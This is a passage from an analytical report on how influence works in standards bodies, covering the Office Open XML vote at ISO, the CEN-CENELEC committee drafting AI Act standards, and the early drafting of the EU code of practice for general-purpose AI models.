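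Much of the bargaining took place before the votes. According to one respondent, NCR, Aironet and Harris agreed on the main issues of the Wi-Fi standard 802.11b outside the meetings and then brought the result to the group. But large companies did not always get their way. One respondent wrote that "No four organizations can make 802.11 do anything." Some respondents said that groups changed a design to deny a head start to a company that already had it in a product.

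Individual votes can also be misleading. Some engineers voted against their employer to look fair. Others opposed a decision but voted for it when their company was about to lose, because only someone who had voted with the majority could later ask the group to reconsider.

Jakobs also cites an earlier survey in which many participants in ISO and the International Telecommunication Union said that speaking at meetings influenced technical decisions most. Ingvarson (2025), in *Who influences standardisation processes?*, counted contributions in an ISO group that considered whether to revise ISO 31000, the risk management standard. Over 38 online meetings, 49 participants made 1,784 spoken or written contributions. Ten people made 72 per cent of them, and five made 46 per cent. Participants whom Ingvarson judged fluent in English made an average of 2.4 contributions per meeting, compared with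 1.0 for the others.

Ingvarson took part in this and other groups and saw some chairs open a discussion by stating their own position. Sometimes a participant ended a discussion by claiming that another standards group had already covered the topic, even though this was not entirely true. Anyone who knows more about other committees than the rest of the room can act as an informal gatekeeper in this way.

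The count leaves out the group's convenor, who may have had the most influence. It also doesn't show whether the frequent speakers changed anything. A person may speak often because nobody agrees with them, and someone else may settle a question with a single remark.

### Influence, better engineering or foresight

Suppose two similar working groups each have a specification that allows a delay of 60 milliseconds. In one group, firm A wants a limit of 20 but expects objections to anything below 50, so it proposes 50 and the group adopts it. In the other, firm B also wants 20 and proposes it. The group rejects that proposal but, after several revisions, adopts a limit of 40 in a text credited to B and four other companies. B's text lowered the limit by twice as much as A's, even though A has a perfect record and B has one rejected proposal and only shared credit for the other.

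Even B may have had no influence, since perhaps 40 was the best engineering choice and the group would have reached it anyway. To test this, engineers with no stake in the result could grade proposals without knowing who wrote them. If large firms' proposals passed more often than others with the same grades, quality would be a less likely explanation. The graders would have to judge the first version of each proposal, because later versions already include the objectors' changes.

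Researchers could also test for influence by following the same engineers' proposals before and after a large company buys their employer, much as Baron and Kanevskaia did for chairs. This would rule out differences in personal ability, but the new employer might provide a better laboratory, which could improve the proposals. If the approval rate rose within weeks, before the laboratory could have made much difference, influence would be the more plausible explanation.

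Neither test would detect a firm that proposes only what it expects to pass. Besides early drafts, researchers could use prototypes or papers from an outside consortium to find out what such a firm wanted. They could also check whether, soon after a known opponent leaves, the firm proposes something it had built years earlier but never submitted. If it does, the opponent probably had influence that no record of votes or contributions would have shown.

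The IETF draws its nominating committee at random from volunteers, which might help researchers measure influence. This committee selects the area directors, who appoint the working group chairs. In some years, chance will give a company more places than its number of volunteers would suggest. Researchers could check whether its employees then become chairs more often, and whether more of its drafts become standards. A lucky draw doesn't improve the company's engineers or their ability to guess what will pass, so neither would explain an increase that followed from the draw. The effect on the text might be too small to detect, because the committee is two appointments away from the working groups.

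## Office Open XML at ISO, 2007 to 2008: a finished text put to a national vote

In December 2006 the industry association Ecma International sent a specification of about 6,000 pages to JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The specification described Office Open XML, the file format of Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The national standards bodies in JTC 1 received the text complete, whereas members of 3GPP argue over a text while they write it.

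Microsoft wrote the first 2,000 pages of Office Open XML. Ecma then set up a technical committee to develop the standard. Two Microsoft employees chaired it, and its members included Apple, Intel, Novell and the British Library. The standard had to be fully compatible with the formats Microsoft had submitted, so members could add detail or correct mistakes but could hardly choose a different design. Of Ecma's 21 members, only IBM voted against the standard.

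ISO already had a standard, OpenDocument, for the same kinds of document, and IBM and Sun Microsystems supported it. Microsoft complained that IBM was lobbying governments to require OpenDocument and exclude other formats. If Microsoft's format were also an ISO standard, governments would find such rules harder to justify.

Ecma used JTC 1's *fast track*, which let an industry body submit its own standard as a draft international standard (ISO, 2008). National bodies had 30 days to point out contradictions with existing standards and then five months to vote. They could comment when they voted but not amend the text. In the first 30 days, some bodies objected that the format overlapped with OpenDocument. Ecma International's *National Body Comments from 30-Day Review of the Fast Track Ballot* (2007) replied that ISO standards often overlap and that the two formats served different needs,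 and the ballot went ahead.

### The two thresholds

Each country had one vote, whatever its size, whereas European standards bodies use weighted votes. A national body could join JTC 1 as a participating member, which had to vote, or as an observer, for which voting was optional. Approval required at least two-thirds of participating members to vote for the standard and at most a quarter of all national bodies to vote against it, excluding abstentions from both counts. An observer could therefore help block a standard by voting against it, but its vote in favor did not count toward the two-thirds.

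The first ballot closed on 2 September 2007. Of the 87 national bodies that responded, 51 voted yes, 18 voted no and 18 abstained. The draft failed both tests, according to ISO's announcement, reproduced in Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007). It passed both in March 2008, after the text was revised at a meeting and national bodies had 30 days to change their votes.

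| Test | Required | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes votes among participating members | At least 66.7% | 53% (17 of 32) | 75% |
| No votes among all national bodies | At most 25% | 26% (18 of 69) | 14% |

In September the draft was one vote short of passing the second test but much further from passing the first. To pass the first, supporters needed five participating members to change from no to yes, or seven to change from no to an abstention. Even if all nine participating members that abstained had voted yes, the draft would still have failed the first test, with 26 of 41 votes, or 63 per cent.

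### New voters

Observers could become participating members shortly before a vote. Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer whose firm represented OASIS, the consortium behind OpenDocument, counted eleven countries that did so in the last two weeks of the ballot. Nine of them voted yes, one voted no and one abstained. Without them, the participating members would have voted 8 in favour and 14 against, and support would have been 36 per cent instead of 53.

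*Frequently Asked Questions regarding DIS-29500 Ballot Resolution Meeting* (Brown, 2007) states that each country's status for the second vote was fixed as of September, so the new members kept theirs and no more countries could upgrade in time. If 32 participating members voted again in March, 75 per cent approval means 24 votes to 8. If the eleven also voted as they had in September, the rest split 15 to 7, or 68 per cent, and the format would have barely passed without the upgrades. The timing suggests that somebody encouraged the eleven to upgrade, but it doesn't show who.

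The evidence of recruitment is better for Sweden. The committee at SIS, the Swedish standards institute, grew from 9 to 34 voting members in two weeks, according to SIS members cited in *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote* (McNevin, 2007). Six of the original nine voted no and three abstained. Twenty-three of the newcomers were certified Microsoft partners, and all of them voted yes.

Microsoft had offered "market assistance" to companies that pledged to vote in its favour, according to The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007). Microsoft's own account, in *Open XML*, is that one employee emailed two partners, asking them to join at their own expense but mentioning marketing and extra support, and withdrew the message within hours. Microsoft also pointed out that SIS allowed late joining, that IBM had been calling many of the same companies, and that Google had also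 joined late.

SIS annulled the vote, officially because one participant had voted twice, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Swedish OpenXML Vote Declared Invalid*. It therefore did not have to rule on the recruitment. Sweden took no position at ISO, so the new members' yes votes did not count, but the original nine would probably have produced a no. Sweden's vote would not have changed the September result in either case. SIS later required members to take part in the work before they could vote.

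The administration of Standard Norge, Norway's national standards body, set the country's final position, so counting the committee's votes would give the wrong answer about who decided it. The committee grew from six or seven members to about 30, and Norway voted no in 2007. In 2008 the administration changed the vote to yes, although a majority of the committee wanted to keep the no. Thirteen of the committee's 23 remaining members resigned that October.

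### Who wrote the answers

The national bodies sent 3,522 comments with their September votes. Ecma, which had submitted the standard, also drafted the proposed replies. It grouped the comments into 1,027 responses, most of which proposed a change to the text, according to Microsoft's *Narrative of the ISO/IEC DIS-29500 BRM Meeting* (2008). ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34's *SC 34 Document Register* (2007) records that the JTC 1 subcommittee on document formats had forwarded the ballot results to Ecma for this purpose.

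Rex Jaeschke, the project editor, was formally responsible for the answers and worked with the support of Ecma's committee. He had signed an earlier Ecma document, *Proposed Timeline for ISO/IEC JTC 1 Fast-Track* (Jaeschke, 2005), as "Rex Jaeschke, Microsoft", but that does not show whom he was working for in 2007.

Ecma sent out the full set of answers on 14 January 2008, six weeks before the meeting that would vote on them. It had already posted drafts on a private website and held four conference calls a week with national bodies. Microsoft's Brian Jones argued that this gave countries time to find the answers they disliked. But Antonis Christofides, a Greek delegate quoted in Updegrove's *What Just Happened?* (2008), wrote that his group had received only the answers to Greece's own comments. The group had glanced through about 80 of them, and learned at the meeting that it should have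 studied all 1,027.

A drafter in this position has an advantage even when everyone else can propose changes. A delegation that disliked one of Ecma's answers had five days to write a better one, explain it and find support for it, while Ecma's version was already before the meeting. If the meeting accepted neither, Ecma's original text remained unchanged.

### Five days in Geneva

More than 100 delegates from 32 countries met in Geneva from 25 to 29 February 2008. The only decisions they could make were instructions to the editor. Brown, who chaired the meeting as convener, had ruled in the FAQ that delegates could not discuss anything that could not lead to such an instruction, nor could they discuss patents and other intellectual property. Press and observers could not attend.

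Countries obtained substantial changes. Office Open XML stored dates as serial numbers, and some old spreadsheets depended on a leap-year error that the program Lotus 1-2-3 introduced in the 1980s. Thirty-three national bodies had asked for ISO's own date format, and the meeting voted 19 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to adopt a German proposal to add it. Canada, responding to a concern from India, persuaded the meeting to separate the features for new documents from those needed only to convert old ones. Denmark reported that all its comments had succeeded.

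Other proposals never came up. Jomar Silva, a Brazilian delegate, said Brazil had promised colleagues at home to present a proposal on converting data from the older file formats, but never got the chance. Christofides wrote that delegates soon "lowered our standards" and raised only changes they thought could pass in the time left. The votes do not show the changes they held back, as Bachrach and Baratz would have predicted.

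By Wednesday the meeting clearly could not discuss everything. The delegates considered several ways of dealing with the rest, including accepting or rejecting all of it at once. They chose a paper ballot by 29 votes to none, with 2 abstentions. Each delegation could vote yes, no or abstain on every remaining answer, or mark only some and cast a single default vote on the others. A simple majority would decide. The delegates received the ballot papers on Thursday and learned the results on Friday.

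Of the 1,027 answers, the meeting accepted 189 (some in amended form) before the paper ballot and 825 through it. The other 13 failed. Microsoft described the 189 as "deeply discussed", but its own narrative lists 126 of them that the meeting accepted together on Wednesday, without individual discussion, because they were minor editorial corrections. That leaves 63 answers, about 6 per cent of the total. The percentage understates how much of the disagreement the delegates discussed, because the 63 included many of the most disputed questions and a single answer could deal with comments from dozens of countries.

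The default votes showed less support than the results did. Updegrove (2008) reported in *Showdown in Geneva* that six delegations chose yes as their default, four chose no, 18 chose to abstain, and four refused to register a position. An answer on which no delegation voted individually would therefore have passed by 6 to 4, with yes votes from 19 per cent of the delegations present. Among participating members alone, the default votes tied 4 to 4.

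So the outcome for some answers depended on whether observers could vote. Updegrove argued that JTC 1's rules allowed only participating members to vote at such a meeting, and Rob Weir of IBM, a US delegate, estimated that more than 100 answers depended on the question. Brown disputed Updegrove's account of the rules. The FAQ, dated three months before the meeting, had listed the voters as "Those present", so critics at least had a chance to object beforehand.

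One innocent explanation for the many abstentions is that, as Microsoft's *more thoughts on last weeks brm* notes, many countries had reviewed only the answers that concerned them. *More thoughts* also argues that voting down a change would have meant preferring the unimproved text. Frank Farance, the head of the US delegation, disagreed with the second point. He said that almost every answer the meeting had discussed needed editing, and that in his field the unedited answers would have been worse than the original text.

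Farance estimated that hundreds of defects remained. However, delegations had chosen to discuss the answers they most wanted to change, so the rest were probably better on average. But nobody had checked the rest together, and a correction in one part of a 6,000-page text can easily conflict with another part.

### The second vote and the appeals

After Geneva, the countries faced a take-it-or-leave-it vote, much like the one Oregon's school boards gave their voters. Brown had explained that the draft would not be revised further and that countries dissatisfied with the meeting could only vote to disapprove it. They had 30 days to decide, while the editor was still working the changes into the text.

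The Czech Republic, Norway and the United Kingdom were among the countries that changed their votes from no to yes. ISO attributed the changes to the revisions, which is plausible for countries that had obtained what they asked for. But national bodies could change their votes for any reason, and in Norway the revisions had not persuaded most of the committee. Despite Farance's criticism, the US committee voted 11 to 4 to approve the text, with one abstention and one vote not cast, according to the US standards agency (NIST, 2008).

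Some critics faulted the procedure but not the participants. In *BRM narrative*, Bray (2008), a Canadian delegate who worked for Sun Microsystems, praised almost everyone in the room, including Microsoft's staff, but wrote that nobody could revise 6,000 pages of complex specification in the time allowed. Jesper Lund Stocholm, a Danish delegate, called the paper ballot the best available option and stressed that the delegates had chosen it. These views are compatible because the fast track had created the shortage of time, and by Wednesday the delegates could choose only how to deal with it.

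Patrick Durusau, the editor of the rival OpenDocument standard, made an unusual argument for a yes vote. He conceded that the draft was rough, but thought that if it were rejected, Microsoft could keep developing a widely used format without giving users and governments a say in the next version. Events partly supported this. The JTC 1 subcommittee took over maintenance of the standard, which Ecma had proposed to do itself, but five of the 16 people at a June 2009 meeting of the subcommittee's maintenance group worked for Microsoft.

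Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. On 30 June 2008 the chief executives of ISO and IEC sent the appeals to the two organisations' management boards, in a memo that Groklaw (2008) published. The boards could stop processing each appeal or set up a conciliation panel. The chief executives advised them to stop, arguing that JTC 1 had followed its rules and that the national bodies had decided the matter by vote. The appeals did not get enough support on the boards, and ISO and IEC published the standard in November 2008.

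The second of those grounds is weak, because a final vote can be valid even if the earlier meeting did not prepare the text properly. The first is stronger, at least for the paper ballot, which no delegation opposed when the meeting adopted it. A JTC 1 working group on procedure later recommended that future resolution meetings give all national bodies an equal say and finish their work in a single session. Updegrove was dismayed because the recommendations largely endorsed what had happened in Geneva.

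ISO and IEC now write their AI standards in SC 42, a subcommittee of the same joint committee. In its summary of a plenary meeting in São Paulo in May 2026, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists SC 42 among its subcommittees and still lists Ecma, under a heading for liaison organisations and bodies that submit their own specifications.

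## The European committee writing standards for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. For example, the Act requires the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but sets no limit. In June 2021, two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC), set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to write AI standards. General-purpose models have a separate code of practice.

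Harmonised standards used to deal mainly with product safety, such as whether a toy catches fire. The AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights, according to *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. An expert who proposes a test for bias in hiring software is therefore also proposing how much unequal treatment the law will allow in practice.

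### From the request to the Official Journal

The European Commission starts the process by asking for standards on particular topics. It sent CEN and CENELEC its first AI request in May 2023 and an amended one in 2025, after the Act became law. Experts appointed by the national standards bodies then write the drafts in working groups. Each finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where the national bodies vote and comment. Other interested parties can send comments through the national bodies. Normally the committee then deals with the comments, and the national bodies hold a *Formal Vote* on the final text. If they approve it, the Commission decides whether to cite the standard in the Official Journal.

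| Step | Who writes or changes the text | Who can only approve, reject or comment | Result of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission | CEN and CENELEC | No work under the request |
| Drafting | Experts in the working groups | Commission officials, as observers | Experts revise the draft |
| Public enquiry | JTC 21, in response to comments | National bodies vote and comment, others comment | JTC 21 revises the draft |
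| Formal Vote | Nobody | National bodies | No European standard for now |
| Citation | Nobody | The Commission | No presumption of conformity |

The Commission drafts EU legislation, and the Council and the Parliament can usually amend it. For the AI Act standards, the Commission chooses the topics and the committee writes the text, which the Commission can refuse to cite. The European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of the standards and could only decide whether to endorse them once they were ready.

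A year later, the European Commission described a larger role in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. They attended meetings and explained the law, but had no votes and did not draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts against the checklist for the final assessment. They found problems with the scope of the standards, the amount of technical detail and how the standards fitted together. The stated purpose was to catch defects early that would otherwise lead to a refusal. Experts who want the Commission to cite their standard have good reason to follow such advice, even though the officials giving it cannot vote.

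If a finished standard does not satisfy the Commission, Article 41 of the AI Act also allows it to write its own *common specifications*. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any, but would reconsider if the standards turned out to be inadequate.

The Commission's threat to write its own specifications is weaker the more trouble it would be to carry out. Suppose the Commission wants a test with a strictness of 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. It could write that test itself, but the delay and effort would be as bad for it as accepting a test 25 points weaker. It will therefore cite any standard of 45 or more, so experts who want a weak test can offer 45. If writing specifications became easier, so that doing so was only as bad as accepting a test 5 points weaker, those experts would have to offer 65.

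The European Parliament and the member states can also object to a cited standard, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### Which countries can block a standard

Under the Internal Regulations of CEN and CENELEC, a standard passes if, excluding abstentions, at least 55 per cent of the national bodies voting are in favour and their countries have at least 65 per cent of the population of all the countries voting. The Council of the European Union uses the same two percentages, but CEN and CENELEC's 34 member countries include some outside the EU, such as Türkiye, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

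These countries have about 629 million people, so opponents with a combined population of more than 220 million can block a standard. The table gives approximate shares for several groups of large countries. Only EU countries apply the AI Act, so the last column shows the shares if only the 27 EU members voted.

| Countries voting no | Share if all 34 vote | Share if only the EU votes |
|---|---|---|
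| Germany and France | 24% | 34% |
| France, Italy and Spain | 28% | 39% |
| Germany, France and Italy | 34% | 47% |
| Germany, France and the UK | 35.2% | – |
| Türkiye, Germany and France | 38% | – |
| Germany, France, Italy and Spain | 41% | 58% |

No two countries can block a standard, whether the count is within the EU or among all 34 members. Within the EU, any three of the four largest countries can. Among all 34 members, Germany, France and Italy fall just short, while Germany, France and the UK can block so narrowly that a small change in population could reverse the result. If Türkiye abstained and everyone else voted, the combined share of Germany, France and Italy would rise from 34 to 39 per cent, enough to block.

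Small countries can block a standard if enough of them vote against it. When all 34 members vote, a standard needs 19 yes votes, so 16 no votes stop it. The 16 smallest members have only about 8 per cent of the population.

No company has a vote at this stage, but a company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies and help decide their positions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory what a large company would do: "I would send my best people to Germany, France, and then echo everywhere". This makes sense under the population rule, because the committees in a few large countries matter much more than the others to anyone trying to block a text. Adopting a text is harder because it also requires a majority of the members.

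### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else was in a meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources, and found 143 people described as involved, either by themselves or by others. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

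However, when the committee's task group on inclusiveness surveyed the experts in March 2025, the results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of them, according to the European Commission.

Both counts can be accurate because their categories differ. Corporate Europe Observatory's figures leave 29 people outside the four groups above. Even if all 29 were officials or independents, only 65 of the 143 people, or 45 per cent, would be from outside companies and consultancies. But a self-employed consultant could reasonably tick "independent" on a questionnaire. If seven of the 24 consultants did so, the share would rise to 72 of 143, or just over half. If all 24 did, it would be 62 per cent.

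The two counts also covered different people. The Commission has said there are more than 200 experts, so the online search missed many of them. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who lists their membership online, but consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have a commercial reason to list theirs. The survey may be biased in the opposite direction if experts who care about inclusiveness were more willing to answer a questionnaire about it.

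In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that most participants still came from industry, though it also called civil society's presence unusually strong for safety standards. Companies therefore probably had a majority in early 2025, but neither count is good enough to show how large it was or whether it lasted.

For the votes, the make-up of the national committees matters more than that of JTC 21. Each national committee works out a position, which the head of its delegation has to present even if that person or their employer disagrees with it. Corporate Europe Observatory examined three national committees that publish their members. More than half of the French committee came from industry and 4 per cent from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. In the United Kingdom, two of the 89 members came from civil society.

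### Who writes and who speaks

Counting members gives equal weight to someone who reads the minutes and someone who writes the draft. One official on a national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote standards, in a committee that could formally have more than a hundred members.

The Observatory interviewed more than ten people, several of them anonymously, and chose whom to quote, so the interviews cannot show how common the practices are. But some accounts support each other. One expert heard people from seven countries express very similar views in a meeting, and later realised they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, also remembered experts from one company defending each other's comments on behalf of different countries. Only a participant's name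 and country came up in the meetings, so a chair looking for consensus could easily mistake one company's view for broad agreement.

Companies also have an advantage when drafting begins. According to Shrishak, working groups often start with an open call for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy can submit it. If that text becomes the first draft, the other participants have to argue for each change, while the company will find the finished standard easy to comply with. Ecma had the same advantage in Geneva, on a larger scale.

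Company employees can influence a national position without departing from it. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. They had to present the agreed positions, but one JTC 21 expert pointed out that a delegate can abstain in a way that makes everyone else object, or support a text half-heartedly. The voting record would show only the abstention or the vote in favour.

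Organisations without votes can hold important posts too. EU law gives small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups a right to take part. Their European organisations receive EU money but have no vote on the standards, so any power index gives them zero. Yet Small Business Standards leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in all the working groups.

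A working group's leader can influence what the group discusses and when it considers a question settled. Most voting members have less influence at that stage, though a leader who openly favoured one side would risk losing the group's trust. Some civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference in the working groups, but Dornier was less certain because the national bodies had not yet voted.

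A lack of money and experience limits what these organisations can do with their access. Their EU funding grew from 2015 to 2023, and the Commission reports average annual grants of €1.37 million to ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC for all their standards work, including AI. But one expert from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents, while some company experts had worked on standards for twenty years.

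### How the threat of refusal changed a draft

The best-documented case of influence in JTC 21 concerns quality management, the procedures a company uses to make sure its systems meet the requirements. A Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, became JTC 21's editor for quality management. An expert who worked on both JTC 21 and the ISO/IEC committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use 42001.

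That would have suited companies that sell worldwide, because they could have followed one standard everywhere. But 42001 is about how an organisation manages its own risks, while the AI Act is about the risks a product creates for other people. The expert said that ISO and IEC's definition of risk would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. The European Commission assessed 42001 and concluded that it could not meet the AI Act's quality management requirements in Article 17.

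JTC 21 eventually agreed to write a new standard, but the dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year. The experts went through the material line by line, following the international text where they could and departing from it where the AI Act required. The result became EN 18286, the first standard for the AI Act.

In this case, we know both the text that powerful participants wanted and the text that replaced it. Claims about anticipated reactions usually lack such evidence. The Commission had no vote, but 42001 was of little use to JTC 21 without the prospect of a citation. The companies' influence is also visible, since the experts still worked from the international text. It is uncertain how much the Commission's judgement added, because the committee might have rejected 42001 anyway. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, also thought that a standard about organisations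 fitted badly with a law about products.

Some interviewees suspected that large companies were deliberately slowing JTC 21's work to keep standard-setting at ISO and IEC, where civil society has less access. The year's delay is consistent with that suspicion, but a real disagreement about an unsuitable text would also have caused a delay.

### The shortcut of October 2025

By autumn 2025 most of the standards were late. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise all their committees, met from 14 to 16 October and adopted what they called exceptional measures. CEN and CENELEC wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

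The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". The boards also decided that if a draft passed its public enquiry, the national bodies would skip the Formal Vote. JTC 21 would address any comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, which it would begin immediately after publication.

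CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as temporary and said they had consulted the organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups. The working groups would still see each draft, and the enquiry would remain open to everyone. They presented the decision as a balance between speed and consensus. The boards decided before the committee's next plenary meeting, which ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) announced for 18 to 21 November in Copenhagen.

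The first measure moved the right to write and amend from the working groups to the drafting group. Experts outside the drafting group could no longer propose clauses while the text was taking shape. They could only comment on a nearly finished draft. If only a handful of people were writing the drafts anyway, this may have changed less than it seems to, but previously any member of the working group could join them by bringing a better text.

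The second measure made a national body's yes vote at the enquiry final. Previously, a body that mostly liked a draft could approve it at the enquiry, ask for improvements, and use the Formal Vote to judge whether the committee had made them. Without a Formal Vote, its comments are held for the next version, so the enquiry is much closer to a choice between accepting the draft as written and rejecting it.

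Suppose the pivotal national body wants a strictness of 60, the draft sets it at 40, and the body considers having no standard as bad as a standard at 30. Under the normal procedure, it could vote yes at the enquiry and ask for 60, and the committee might settle on 50 before the Formal Vote. Under the shortcut, it would still vote yes because it prefers 40 to no standard, but the standard would stay at 40.

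The promise of a next version is weaker than it sounds, because the standard at 40 stays in force if the revision fails. Countries that are satisfied with 40 can then block any stricter version if together they have more than 35 per cent of the population. Before publication, the same countries would have needed a majority to get a standard at 40. Early text has a similar advantage at 3GPP, where removing a clause takes many more votes than keeping it out.

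National bodies with strong objections can still vote no at the enquiry, and if enough of them do, JTC 21 has to revise the draft. The measures therefore mainly weaken members that would accept a draft but want it improved. They also weaken civil society groups, whose influence comes from comments and discussion rather than votes.

Speed is valuable, however, because without a harmonised standard every company has to work out for itself how to comply, which is hardest for small companies. The measures also left the last check on the text in place, since the Commission can still refuse to cite a hurried standard.

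### EN 18286 and the drafts behind it

The enquiry on the draft of EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, two weeks after the boards' decision. Because the draft was so close to enquiry when the boards met, it was probably not one of the six for the drafting group. The organisations approved the standard in June 2026, according to CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption to 12 July, which may refer to a later formal step.

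CEN and CENELEC announced the approval without giving the voting results or saying whether the national bodies had skipped the Formal Vote. An enquiry normally lasts twelve weeks, so this one would have ended in January, about five months before the approval. That was long enough for either a Formal Vote or revisions without one, so the dates do not show which happened. Comparing the enquiry draft with the published text would help determine this. If national bodies asked for technical changes and none appear in the published version, JTC 21 probably left them for the next version.

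The Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 and did not use its veto. Companies that follow the standard now have a presumption of conformity with Article 17, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes. The presumption covers only quality management, so a company still has to show in other ways that, for instance, its system is accurate enough or that people can oversee it properly.

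CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists risk management, cybersecurity and logging (automatically recording what a system does) among the subjects of the standards that will follow. The prefix in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) indicates that the Slovenian edition of the logging text, dated 1 July 2026, was still a draft.

Meanwhile, an amendment to the AI Act postponed the requirements for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) says the delay was meant to allow time for the standards. As the original date approached, a national body that rejected a draft risked leaving its companies to face the law without a standard. Until the new dates come closer, rejecting a weak draft carries less of that risk. The postponement also removes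 much of the urgency that CEN and CENELEC gave as the reason for their shortcut.

In October 2026, the European Commission proposed faster procedures for all harmonised standards. Companies could use some interim results to show that they comply before a standard is complete, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026). This could make early drafters more powerful, because companies might build their systems around a text before the national bodies had voted on the final version. In urgent or highly specialised cases, other standards organisations could contribute technical work, which would reduce the control that CEN, CENELEC and their telecommunications counterpart ETSI have over drafting.

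### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission was not doing enough to make the process transparent and balanced. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes, make consultants name their clients, and apply rules similar to those for its own expert groups. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry that September.

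The legal dispute was about when a standard becomes part of the law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest required the European Commission to disclose the ones in that case. The Commission argued that this applied only after a standard was cited in the Official Journal. It said that drafts and minutes had no legal effect before then, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

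It also rejected the comparison with expert groups, whose members have to declare that they have no conflict of interest. The same rule in JTC 21 would exclude the companies that make AI systems. That is a good argument against banning these companies from the committee, but a rule could let their experts take part and still require them to disclose their employers and clients.

The Commission cannot supply the experts' affiliations because CEN and CENELEC's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert, but not who employs that person. The officials who monitor JTC 21 therefore cannot use the platform to check whether experts from seven countries work for the same company.

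In April 2026, Anjinho praised the Commission's detailed answers in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, but wrote that important questions about transparency remained. She noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require releasing agendas, minutes and participant lists.

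In her decision of 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards organisations accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the organisations more open, and made several suggestions.

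The finding was about the Commission's conduct, so it does not establish whether large companies dominate JTC 21. Publishing affiliations would let outsiders check the claim about experts with the same line manager, and publishing dated drafts would let them trace whose amendments survived, as researchers have done at 3GPP. The Commission's October proposal includes new transparency requirements for standards organisations, but the European Parliament and the Council still have to consider it.

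## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models: many commenters, few drafters

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), legislators added these rules late and left them vague, and harmonised standards would have taken too long to write. The Act therefore provides for a code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. Thirteen people wrote the code, and about a thousand could comment on the text but not vote on it.

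### From the first draft to approval

The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models, organised the drafting of the code. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening plenary on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Office chose independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. These experts wrote the drafts, and everyone else could comment at meetings or in writing.

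The chairs published drafts in November 2024, on 19 December 2024 and on 11 March 2025. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

Comments on the first draft closed on 28 November, which left the chairs three weeks to address 354 written submissions before the second draft came out. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that they had mainly clarified and added detail, and that they might not have got to the passages they left unchanged. Comments affected the text only if the drafters acted on them, and the drafters did not have time to act on them all.

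Companies that make general-purpose models, known as providers, also had their own workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft. The working groups first discussed the text in the week of 18 November, after the first draft was published. Until then, other participants could influence it mainly through a written consultation, which drew 427 submissions.

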